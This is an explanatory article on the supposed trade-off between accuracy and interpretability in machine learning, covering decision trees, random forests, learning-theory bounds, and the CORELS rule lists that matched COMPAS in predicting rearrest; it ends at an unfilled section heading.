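# The Performance-Interpretability Trade-off in Machine Learning: Why Simple Models Underperform and What Simplification and Interpretable Design Achieve

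## Simple models, opaque models and the claimed trade-off

In machine learning, the performance-interpretability trade-off is the claim that the models that predict best are the hardest for people to understand, and that a model simple enough to follow will usually make more mistakes. A model is interpretable if a person can follow, at least in part, how it gets from input to prediction without needing a second model to explain it. An opaque model, or black box, is too complicated to follow in this way. Logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours and small decision trees usually count as interpretable, while random forests and large neural networks usually count as opaque. The claim matters in practice because lenders, hospitals and courts all use predictive models. If it is true, a bank that wants to give applicants the reasons for its decisions must accept more bad loans.

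### Learning from examples

All five of these models belong to supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to examples with known answers and then applies it to new cases. For example, a bank might have records on 10,000 past borrowers that show each borrower's debt ratio (debts divided by yearly income), the number of late payments in the past year, and whether the borrower defaulted. The first two are features and the third is the label. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

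Google's *Overfitting and pruning* explains that a decision tree can classify every training example correctly and still do badly on new ones, because it has fitted the noise in the data along with the pattern. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data and score the model on those. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman recalls a 1970s project to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. The project used a random 25,000 of its 30,000 compounds of known structure for training and the other 5,000 for testing. The resulting decision tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. However, a random split ensures that the test cases resemble the training cases, and the cases a model is later used on may not.

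Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right, but a useless model can score well on it. If nine borrowers in ten repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 90% accurate. Accuracy also depends on a cutoff, since most models output a probability and the bank has to choose how much risk is too much. A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots, for every possible cutoff, the share of defaulters the model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags. Google's *Classification* explains that the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen good borrower. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.0, and a coin flip has 0.5. The model that predicts repayment for everybody also gets 0.5, because it gives every borrower the same risk.

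### Five ways to decide on a loan

Suppose a new applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments. The numbers below are invented, but the procedures are real.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability. With weights that training might produce, the score is

$$s = -3 + 2.5 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 2 = -0.4$$

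and the probability of default is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, or about 40%. A bank with a cutoff of 50% approves the loan.

K-nearest neighbours fits no weights. The bank keeps its records of past borrowers, finds the k most similar to the applicant, and predicts the outcome most common among them. If k is five and three of those five borrowers defaulted, the method predicts default and the bank refuses the loan.

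A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the features. Suppose the first question is whether a loan applicant has more than one late payment, and the next is whether their debt ratio is above 0.35. An applicant for whom both answers are yes reaches a leaf, an endpoint of the tree. If 55% of the training borrowers in that leaf defaulted, the tree predicts default. The training algorithm chose both questions and their thresholds by picking a split at each step that separates defaulters from the rest.

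A random forest is a large collection of such trees, 50 or 100 in Breiman's description, each grown with some randomness. If the bank recorded 20 features, for example, each split might choose from only a few of them, picked at random. Each tree casts one vote on the applicant, and the forest predicts the outcome with the most votes, so it predicts default if 62 of 100 trees vote for default.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and sends the result to the next layer, until a final unit produces a probability. A small network with one layer of 16 units between the two features and the output has 65 adjustable numbers, compared with three in the regression, and none of the 65 represents a quantity such as "the effect of one more late payment".

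### What it means to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretable" covers several different things and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its learning algorithm well enough to know, for instance, that training will settle on a single solution.

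The bank's regression qualifies on all three counts. Anyone with a calculator can redo the sum, each weight describes how one feature changes the predicted risk, and mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique answer. The small tree does well on the first two counts but less well on the third. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error, so the bank can predict little about which tree it will get from knowing the training procedure.

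Nearest neighbours is unusual in having no learned parameters to inspect and hardly any training stage to understand. Its "parts" are past borrowers, whom a loan officer can look up and compare with the applicant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) classes it as algorithmically transparent because the procedure is clear, but uses the term to refer to how the model turns an input into an output, which is not Lipton's sense.

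How well people can understand a simple model depends on its size. A balanced tree with a thousand leaves needs only about ten questions for any one applicant, so a person can trace a single decision, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind or summarize the bank's policy from it. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the same point about deep trees and regressions with hundreds of features. In a large regression, even the individual weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

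Nearest neighbours has a different problem when there are a hundred features. Any two borrowers differ somewhat on dozens of them, and the differences add up to much the same total for every pair. It becomes difficult to tell points apart by distance, as *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes. The five "most similar" borrowers may be barely more similar than the rest, and a loan officer could not judge their similarity by reading through a hundred columns.

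Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a bloated tree. Some later work takes size into account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, limits the depth of its trees so that they stay simulatable. We therefore learn little about interpretability from comparing trees and networks in general unless we know how big each model is.

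### Why anyone wants the reasons

Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to cases where a test score does not capture everything people care about.

A readable model can help people find errors, often in the data. Starting in 2007, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using records that included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable data from the nineteenth century. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem, which raised accuracy overall. This is one researcher's account of one very noisy problem, but the mechanism is plausible because an engineer who sees a weight with the wrong sign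 knows where to look for errors.

People also want to contest decisions. An applicant who learns that two late payments decided the outcome can reply that one of them belongs to someone else. Lipton, writing about European rules on automated decisions, observed that an explanation helps with this only if it makes claims that could be false and gives the person a way to challenge them. Telling the applicant only that "the model weighed many factors" does neither.

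Another reason to want an interpretable model is to check it before use. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had this in mind when it set up its programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals, gives the example of a test operator who has to understand why an autonomous system makes its decisions before choosing how to use it on future missions, which may look nothing like the test data.

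Openness can also make a model easier to game. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers who know what goes into the score can improve it by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same. Lipton points out that this doesn't change their ability to repay a debt.

### The claim and its history

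Breiman made the best-known early statement of the trade-off in 2001. He had helped invent CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, and had seen how readable a tree could be. In the late 1970s he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree grown from data on delays in criminal cases. One of its splits singled out District N as slow, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. In 2001 Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Random forests, which he was then developing, got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because no one could untangle a vote among a hundred trees.

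Breiman based his grades for prediction on an experiment comparing single CART trees with forests on ten datasets. The forest had the lower test error on every one. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset, but only slightly, from 25.3% to 24.2%, on a diabetes dataset. From results like these he concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and that simple functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the medieval philosopher's preference for simplicity. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

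The experiment shows that a forest usually beats a CART tree, but not that it beats every tree of readable size. CART chooses its splits one at a time by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Rudin thinks that was about all a computer could manage in 1984. For some of those datasets, there may have been a better small tree that CART didn't find.

Fifteen years later, DARPA wrote in a call for proposals of an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and the next day its programme manager showed prospective applicants a chart of the claim. The chart, in the slides of Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, places model families by accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees are the least accurate and most explainable. Neither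 axis has units or numbers, and the word "notional" appears on the slide. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again as a notional graph.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) denied that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general and objected that the figure was not based on data. She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) still included a version of the figure in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but cautioned that it assumes complex problems and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

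Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. The most accurate models built so far are often opaque, and few would dispute this for images or language. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) formulates the strict trade-off as a stronger claim, that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Breiman's ten datasets support the first claim but cannot establish the second, and a chart without data supports neither claim.

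### Two remedies

Anyone who wants both accuracy and reasons has two standard ways to go about it, and DARPA's programme planned to fund work on each.

The first remedy is model simplification, which starts from an accurate opaque model and derives a simpler one that approximates it. The bank could train a forest, record its output for every past borrower, and then train a small tree to reproduce those outputs. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs in this way is called distillation. The small tree may then replace the forest, or it may serve as a surrogate, which explains the forest's decisions while the forest goes on making them. Either way, the tree needs an accuracy score, which measures how often it is right about borrowers, and a fidelity score, which measures how often its output matches the forest's. If a surrogate's fidelity is 92%, then for eight in every hundred applicants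 it explains a decision that the forest did not make. Rudin warns that even where the two models agree, they may rely on different features, because features in real data overlap and one can stand in for another.

The second remedy is to make the model interpretable by design, which means constraining its form before or during training so that people can read the model itself. Rudin describes such a model as constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain. The bank might cap its tree at eight leaves, or require that the predicted risk never fall as late payments rise. It might also choose a generalized additive model (GAM), which learns one curve for each feature and adds them up:

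$$F(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{debt ratio}) + f_2(\text{late payments})$$

A loan officer can plot each curve and see where the risk climbs and where it levels off. Because the curves are the model itself, they show how it actually reached its decision. However, the model can only add the curves together. If default depends on a combination of debts and late payments that no sum of two curves can express, training on more records will not remove the resulting error.

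## Why restricting a model can cost accuracy, and when it costs nothing

A bank that chooses an additive model rules out every other kind. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) developed a theory of what happens to accuracy when a learner must choose only from interpretable models. They assumed only that someone can judge whether each model the learner might produce is interpretable, and they left the term undefined because researchers disagree on what it means.

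### Learning within a smaller class

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the full class of permitted models and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the subset judged interpretable. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all decision trees with up to 200 leaves, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might contain those with at most eight. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains neural networks of various depths, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might contain those with no hidden layer, which are linear models. The subset doesn't need a simple description, and could even consist of the opaque models that some simple surrogate approximates well. However, the judgement must not depend on the training data, and it must be yes or no. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no judgement is a simplification.

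The learner looks at $m$ training examples and picks the model in its class that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Call that model $\hat h$. Its risk $R(\hat h)$ is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest risk of any model in the class. The risk then splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

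Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and no amount of data removes it. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because limited data lead the learner to some other model. Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ is at least as good as the best one in $\mathcal{H}_I$:

$$R^*(\mathcal{H}) \le R^*(\mathcal{H}_I)$$

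Demanding interpretability can therefore never lower the approximation error. If it improves accuracy, the improvement has to come from estimation.

Estimation error depends on how far a model's score on the training data can stray from its true risk. Suppose that no model in the class looks more than three points better or worse than it is. The learner might pick a model that looks three points too good over the best model, which looks three points too bad, so its choice is at most six points worse than the best. In a large class, some models will fit the training data by luck, and the possible discrepancy grows. The usual measure of a class's size for this purpose is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimation error is at most a constant times

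$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

A subset of a model class cannot have a higher VC dimension than the full class. Restricting the class therefore tightens this limit on estimation error, but it either raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged.

### A small tree against a large one

Suppose a bank lends to a risky group in which about half of the borrowers default. The best tree with at most eight leaves is wrong for 20% of new borrowers, and the best with at most 200 leaves is wrong for 16%. Suppose also that the estimation error, like the bound, grows with the square root of the maximum number of leaves. It is $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the small trees and $5/\sqrt{m}$ for the large ones, which can have 25 times as many leaves. All of these numbers are invented.

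| Training examples | Error, at most 8 leaves | Error, at most 200 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% + 5% = 25% | 16% + 25% = 41% |
| 10,000 | 20% + 1% = 21% | 16% + 5% = 21% |
| 250,000 | 20% + 0.2% = 20.2% | 16% + 1% = 17% |

With records on 400 borrowers, the bank's readable tree is much more accurate than the unrestricted model. At 10,000 borrowers the two are equally accurate, and beyond that the restriction lowers accuracy by at most four points.

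The case analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues generalizes this table. When the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the larger class, even that class has little estimation error left for a restriction to reduce. Accuracy then falls if the best interpretable model is clearly worse than the best model overall, and otherwise hardly changes. With a moderate amount of data, the reduction in estimation error may equal or exceed the rise in approximation error, in which case the restriction leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. The data also matter, because a class with a huge VC dimension may behave like a much smaller one on a particular kind of input.

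Restricting a model does not always reduce its estimation error. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity divided by $m$, without the square root. With 10,000 examples and capacities of 200 and 8, and ignoring constants, the larger class has an estimation error of about $200/10{,}000 = 2\%$, while the smaller, imperfect class has one of about $\sqrt{8/10{,}000} = 2.8\%$. The larger class then has both the more accurate best model and the lower estimation error. This is more likely in a task such as reading printed letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, than in lending, where one of two identical applicants may repay and the other default.

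*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) also treats interpretability as a constraint and concludes that a trade-off arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. Rudin expects such cases to be uncommon, because when a great many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

Some constraints can reduce accuracy only by a limited amount. Under the bank's rule, predicted risk must never fall as late payments rise. A model that ignores late payments obeys this rule, so the best model that obeys it is at least as accurate as the best model without that feature. The constraint can therefore reduce accuracy no more than dropping the feature would, as Kriuk (2026) points out in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*. Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfire records by forcing predicted severity to move in a fixed direction with each of four weather features.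 The constraint lowered a score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.047 when the model also had the fire's coordinates, and by 0.347 when it did not. Location can stand in for weather, so the constraint did less damage when the model had coordinates. When a constraint barely reduces accuracy, the reason may lie more in the other features available to the model than in the constraint itself.

### Logistic regression and exclusive-or

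Approximation error is easiest to see when a simple model fails however much data it has. Suppose that borrowers earn either euros or dollars, owe either euros or dollars, and default exactly when the two currencies differ. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the income is in dollars and $x_2 = 1$ if the debt is. Default is then the exclusive-or of the two features, meaning that it occurs when one of them is 1 but not both.

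Logistic regression with a 50% cutoff predicts default when $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$. Classifying both kinds of defaulter correctly requires $b + w_1 > 0$ and $b + w_2 > 0$, which add up to $2b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. Classifying both kinds of good borrower correctly requires $b \le 0$ and $b + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$, which add up to $2b + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. The two sums contradict each other, so the model can classify at most three of the four kinds of borrower correctly. For example, with $b = -0.5$ and both weights equal to 1, it is wrong only about people who both earn and owe dollars.

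Ordinary training does even worse. If the four kinds are equally common, neither currency alone is related to default, so the best-fitting regression sets every weight to zero and gives everyone a 50% risk. A generalized additive model does no better, because its curve over a two-valued feature is just two numbers, and the same sums rule it out.

Adding a column for the product $x_1x_2$ solves the problem, because the score $-0.5 + x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is right for all four kinds. A single column for "currencies differ" would make the model both perfect and easier to read, but somebody has to think of it. An analyst who instead adds every product of two features gets 4,950 new columns from 100 features, and adding every product of three creates 161,700 more. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports this trade-off within linear models, where extra terms captured non-linear relationships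 and raised accuracy, but the number of terms grew sharply.

### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

K-nearest neighbours can handle the two currencies, since a borrower's closest matches share both. It works less well with many features, because even the closest matches can then be far away. If each of $p$ features runs from 0 to 1 and past borrowers are spread evenly over the resulting cube, a smaller cube that contains a fraction $r$ of them has sides of length $r^{1/p}$. For a cube containing 1% of the borrowers, that length is 0.01 with one feature, 0.63 with ten and 0.955 with a hundred.

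Bourel (2019), in *Curse of dimensionality*, gives the ten-dimensional case and concludes that such neighbourhoods are no longer "local". The lecture notes *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* credit the example to a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. They add that the nearest neighbours of a point at the centre can lie closer to the edge of the cube than to the point. If risk peaks at the centre, all of those neighbours have lower risk, so their average underestimates the risk there.

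Using fewer neighbours makes the neighbourhood only slightly smaller, and the prediction becomes erratic because it depends on only a few cases. In ten dimensions, a cube with a side of 0.1 holds one ten-billionth of the data, so the bank would need ten billion past borrowers to expect one inside it.

This problem comes from a shortage of data, not a limit on what the method can express. With unlimited records and a suitable k, nearest neighbours can get arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions. Real data are also easier to work with than data spread evenly through a cube. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent include among their working assumptions that real inputs concentrate near regions of much lower dimension. A table with a hundred columns that mostly rise and fall together may behave more like one with five.

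### Decision trees and parity

Each split in a decision tree leaves less data for the next one. If every split halves the borrowers it receives, a tree trained on 10,000 borrowers has only about ten in each leaf after ten levels of splits, and a majority among ten is weak evidence for a prediction.

Some rules need all of those splits. Under the parity rule, which extends exclusive-or to ten yes-or-no features, a borrower defaults when an odd number of the answers are yes. Changing any one answer flips the outcome, so a leaf reached after testing only nine features still holds equal numbers of defaulters and good borrowers. Every path has to test all ten, so the tree needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. A person can state the rule in one sentence, but a tree can't count the yes answers and needs a separate path for every combination.

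Exclusive-or itself needs only four leaves, but the standard algorithms may not find them. CART and its relatives are greedy: they take whichever split helps most at once. CART measures the impurity of a group as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of defaulters. Impurity is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group, and the gain from a split is the impurity before it minus the weighted average afterwards. In the currency example, half of all borrowers default, so the impurity starts at 1. Splitting by income currency leaves two groups in which half still default, and the gain is

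$$1 - \left(\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1\right) = 0$$

Debt currency also yields zero, and so does the day of the week the borrower applied. With dozens of irrelevant features in the table, the algorithm has no basis for picking either of the two that matter. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) note in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that an algorithm that splits on correlation may build a tree exponentially large in the number of features before it beats guessing.

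More data does little to help greedy trees on such targets. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. If few features matter, the number needed to search for the best tree as a whole grows only with $\log d$. The proof assumes independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, which is artificial but allows an exact comparison.

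A greedy algorithm can still succeed if one feature gives even a weak signal on its own. If dollar debts were slightly riskier than euro debts overall, the first split would show a small gain, and the second would then show a large one. Tan and colleagues found that, roughly, the general condition is that the effects making up the rule can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. They also found that the number of examples required grows at least with the inverse square of the signal's strength, so a signal half as strong needs at least about four times the data.

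Such failures can occur even when the features are not perfectly balanced, as is usually the case in real data. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach had proved that small random changes to the feature frequencies let the greedy method succeed when only a few features matter, and they conjectured that this holds for every rule a shallow tree can express. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) disproved the conjecture with a counterexample in which some features determine which one of many others holds the answer. Each of those others is weakly related to the outcome, so the greedy algorithm splits on them first and leaves the features it should have started with until last. Its tree can need a depth exponential in the depth of the best tree.

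### Averaging many trees

Statisticians describe the instability that Breiman saw in trees as high variance, meaning that a tree's prediction for a given applicant changes a lot from one training sample to the next. A forest reduces the variance by averaging. If each of $B$ trees has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

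Adding trees removes the second term but leaves the first. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that a forest therefore needs trees that are diverse as well as numerous.

*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) measures this in a simulation. The outcome was the sum of five features plus an equal amount of noise, and each training set had 100 examples. A single tree had a variance of 7.03. Averaging 500 trees, each grown on its own random resample of the data, reduced the variance to 1.06, because the correlation between trees was 0.15. A random forest, which also limited each split to one randomly chosen feature, reduced the correlation to 0.07 and the variance to 0.53.

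The last step raised the squared bias, which measures systematic error, from 0.66 to 1.13, because the trees could not choose their splits freely. A single resampled tree would have a total squared error of about 12.7, compared with 6.70 for the plain average and 6.63 for the forest. Each figure includes 5.02 of noise that no model could have predicted. Averaging produced nearly all of the improvement, and the forest's extra randomness added about 1%. When Revelas and colleagues made the signal six times as strong as the noise, the plain average had a lower error than the forest, 2.20 against 2.34.

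A forest therefore improves on a single tree mostly by reducing estimation error. Its trees can be large and erratic because averaging cancels much of the variation between them, whereas a tree that has to be readable on its own must stay small, which makes it more biased. But averaging does not fix every failure of a single tree. Tan and colleagues showed that their negative result for exclusive-or also applies to forests, because every tree lacks the same information about where to split.

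### Features that a network learns

A neural network can compute the missing column itself, using two hidden units for the two currencies. The first unit switches on if at least one currency is the dollar, the second switches on only if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. Ten units are enough for the parity of ten features. Unit $j$ switches on if at least $j$ answers are yes, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With seven yes answers, units one to seven are on and the total is $1-1+1-1+1-1+1 = 1$, while with six the total is 0.

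Ten units can replace 1,024 leaves because every unit contributes to every borrower's prediction, while a leaf affects only the few borrowers who reach it. Bengio and colleagues counted the regions each kind of model can distinguish. With $N$ parameters, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method can distinguish a number roughly proportional to $N$, while a network whose units combine freely can distinguish a number that grows exponentially with the number of active units. Sixteen on-off units, for example, allow 65,536 combinations.

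This matters most for pixels and text, where a single input means almost nothing by itself. A linear model of raw photographs gives each pixel one fixed weight, so if a cat moves ten pixels to the left, the weights no longer line up with it. Bengio and colleagues thought linear models alone were hopeless for vision and language unless someone supplies suitable features. Nearest neighbours and similar methods can represent the right function, but they need examples of each variation. If position, size, lighting, pose, breed and background each came in ten versions, there would be a million combinations. In 2012, a deep network cut the lowest error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 26.1% to 15.3%.

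In tabular data, people have often already built the useful features. The bank's debt ratio is a kind of learned feature, because some analyst realized that debts divided by income predicts default better than either number alone. When the columns are this informative, a network has less to discover, and the accuracy gap between simple and opaque models should narrow. Bengio and colleagues add that linear models remain useful on top of learned features. Much of an image classifier's opacity therefore comes from its features rather than the final step from features to answer.

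A network that can represent a rule may still need too many examples to learn it. Tan and colleagues compared their trees with published results on two-layer networks. One training method learns exclusive-or from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, $d$, far fewer than a greedy tree needs. For the parity of $k$ features, the guarantee they cite requires a number of examples that grows like $d^{k-1}$. With ten relevant features among 100, that is $10^{18}$ examples. A ten-unit network can represent this rule, but the guarantee gives no practical way to find it.

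### The difficulty of finding the best simple model

So far we have assumed that the learner always finds the model with the fewest training mistakes. Real algorithms often miss it, and Dziugaite and colleagues call the shortfall optimization error. A greedy tree that fails on exclusive-or has a large optimization error, because the class of four-leaf trees contains a perfect model that the search did not find.

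A better search may take too long. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for many other problems where none is known. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) extended the result to learners that may ask for the right answer on any input they choose, as is possible when turning an existing opaque model into a tree. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the tree may be twice as large as necessary, or larger by any other fixed multiple. A faster algorithm from 1989 exists, but its trees can be much larger than the best one. For 20 features and a best tree of eight leaves, it guarantees only a tree with on the order of $20^{\log_2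 8} = 8{,}000$ leaves.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which giving up readability makes a rule much easier to learn. Suppose the true rule has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "two late payments and no savings". This form is fairly readable, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably learn a rule in this form in reasonable time. However, any such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements of the form "u or v or w", with one condition from each of A, B and C. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $(2n)^3$ possible triples, or 64,000 for 20 features. The learner can start by requiring all of them and strike out every one that fails for a known positive case. This is quick and fits the data perfectly, but the resulting list may contain thousands of triples, and the number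 of examples needed grows with $n^3$ instead of $n$. Both forms can express the true rule exactly, so requiring the readable one adds computing time but no approximation error.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and the trees that people can read are small. Newer algorithms reuse the solutions to repeated subproblems and can find the best tree of limited size for datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, can also prove that its answer is the best. But in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, one optimal-tree method took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-growing.

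Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, measured the effect of the extra search on 109 real datasets. On average, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than the greedy ones. With a fixed depth limit, greedy trees remained less accurate even as the amount of data grew. Without a limit, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of optimal trees, but only by growing much larger. Earlier studies had disagreed about which kind was more accurate, and van der Linden and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to whether the greedy trees had a depth limit.

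Part of the poor reputation of small trees, though probably not most of it, therefore comes from the algorithms used to grow them. In one of the earlier studies, the average gain from optimal search was one or two percentage points for trees of equal depth, while the forest in Breiman's letter-recognition experiment beat the CART tree by nine points.

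## Predicting rearrest with three rules

Judges in the United States use risk scores when they decide on bail and parole. One widely used score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10. It uses more than 130 inputs, many from a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the person has moved in the past year. The company that sells it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. This secrecy, rather than complexity, makes COMPAS opaque. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the formula if they were allowed to see it.

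Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a model that anyone could read and that predicted as well. They used the records of 6,907 people who received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 46% of these people faced a new criminal charge, which counts here as rearrest. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced a list that works from the top down:

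1. Predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Of the rest, predict rearrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Of those still left, predict rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everybody else, the prediction is no rearrest.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time testing on a different part and training on the other nine. The ten resulting rule lists differed slightly. In most of them the second age band ended at 22, and three had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For COMPAS, a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of rearrest.

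| Model | Inputs | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | more than 130 | 66.0% |
| CORELS rule lists | age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| "No rearrest" for everybody | none | 54% |

Accuracy varied by nearly two points between parts of the test data, so the rule lists' half-point lead is weak evidence that they predict better. CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS was a ready-made tool.

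COMPAS is not a complicated machine learning model, so matching it provides little evidence about the trade-off. Angelino and colleagues made a more relevant comparison with eight other algorithms, including random forests, and found that none differed significantly from CORELS in accuracy. However, they ran most of these algorithms with default settings and gave them yes-or-no features such as "aged 21 to 22". A random forest given exact ages and numbers of offences might have done better.

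Short lists also leave fewer chances for typing errors. Rudin notes that such errors in COMPAS questionnaires have sometimes changed bail decisions. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

### How CORELS proves that a list is optimal

CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

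where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. For Broward County, $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to prevent mistakes on at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people.

CORELS chose its rules from about 122 conditions, each using at most two features. There are 1.8 million ways to arrange three of these conditions in order, and about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to arrange ten. Finding the best sparse model is hard in the worst case, but CORELS can use branch and bound to rule out most lists without evaluating them individually.

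CORELS builds each list from the top. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The error plus the penalty so far is therefore a lower bound on $R$ for every list that starts with the same rules. Suppose the best complete list found so far has three rules and an error of 33%, which gives $R = 0.33 + 3 \times 0.005 = 0.345$. If an unfinished list has two rules that already misclassify 34% of all cases, its lower bound is $0.34 + 2 \times 0.005 = 0.35$. No list that begins with those two rules can beat 0.345, so CORELS discards them all.

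Other shortcuts reduce the search further. CORELS drops any list containing a rule that correctly classifies less than a share $\lambda$ of the cases, because such a rule cannot improve accuracy enough to offset its penalty. When several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in different orders, it keeps only the best order. Once no lists remain to check, the best one found is certain to be optimal. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute on the Broward data. Most of the search time goes into proving that the best list is optimal. On police stop-and-frisk records from New York, CORELS found the best list in about 8 milliseconds but took 70 seconds to prove that no list was better. When the penalty was cut to a quarter, which allows longer lists, the whole search took about 27 minutes.

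The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen penalty and the available conditions. A different list might be better for new defendants, and a different kind of model might predict better.

### ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS

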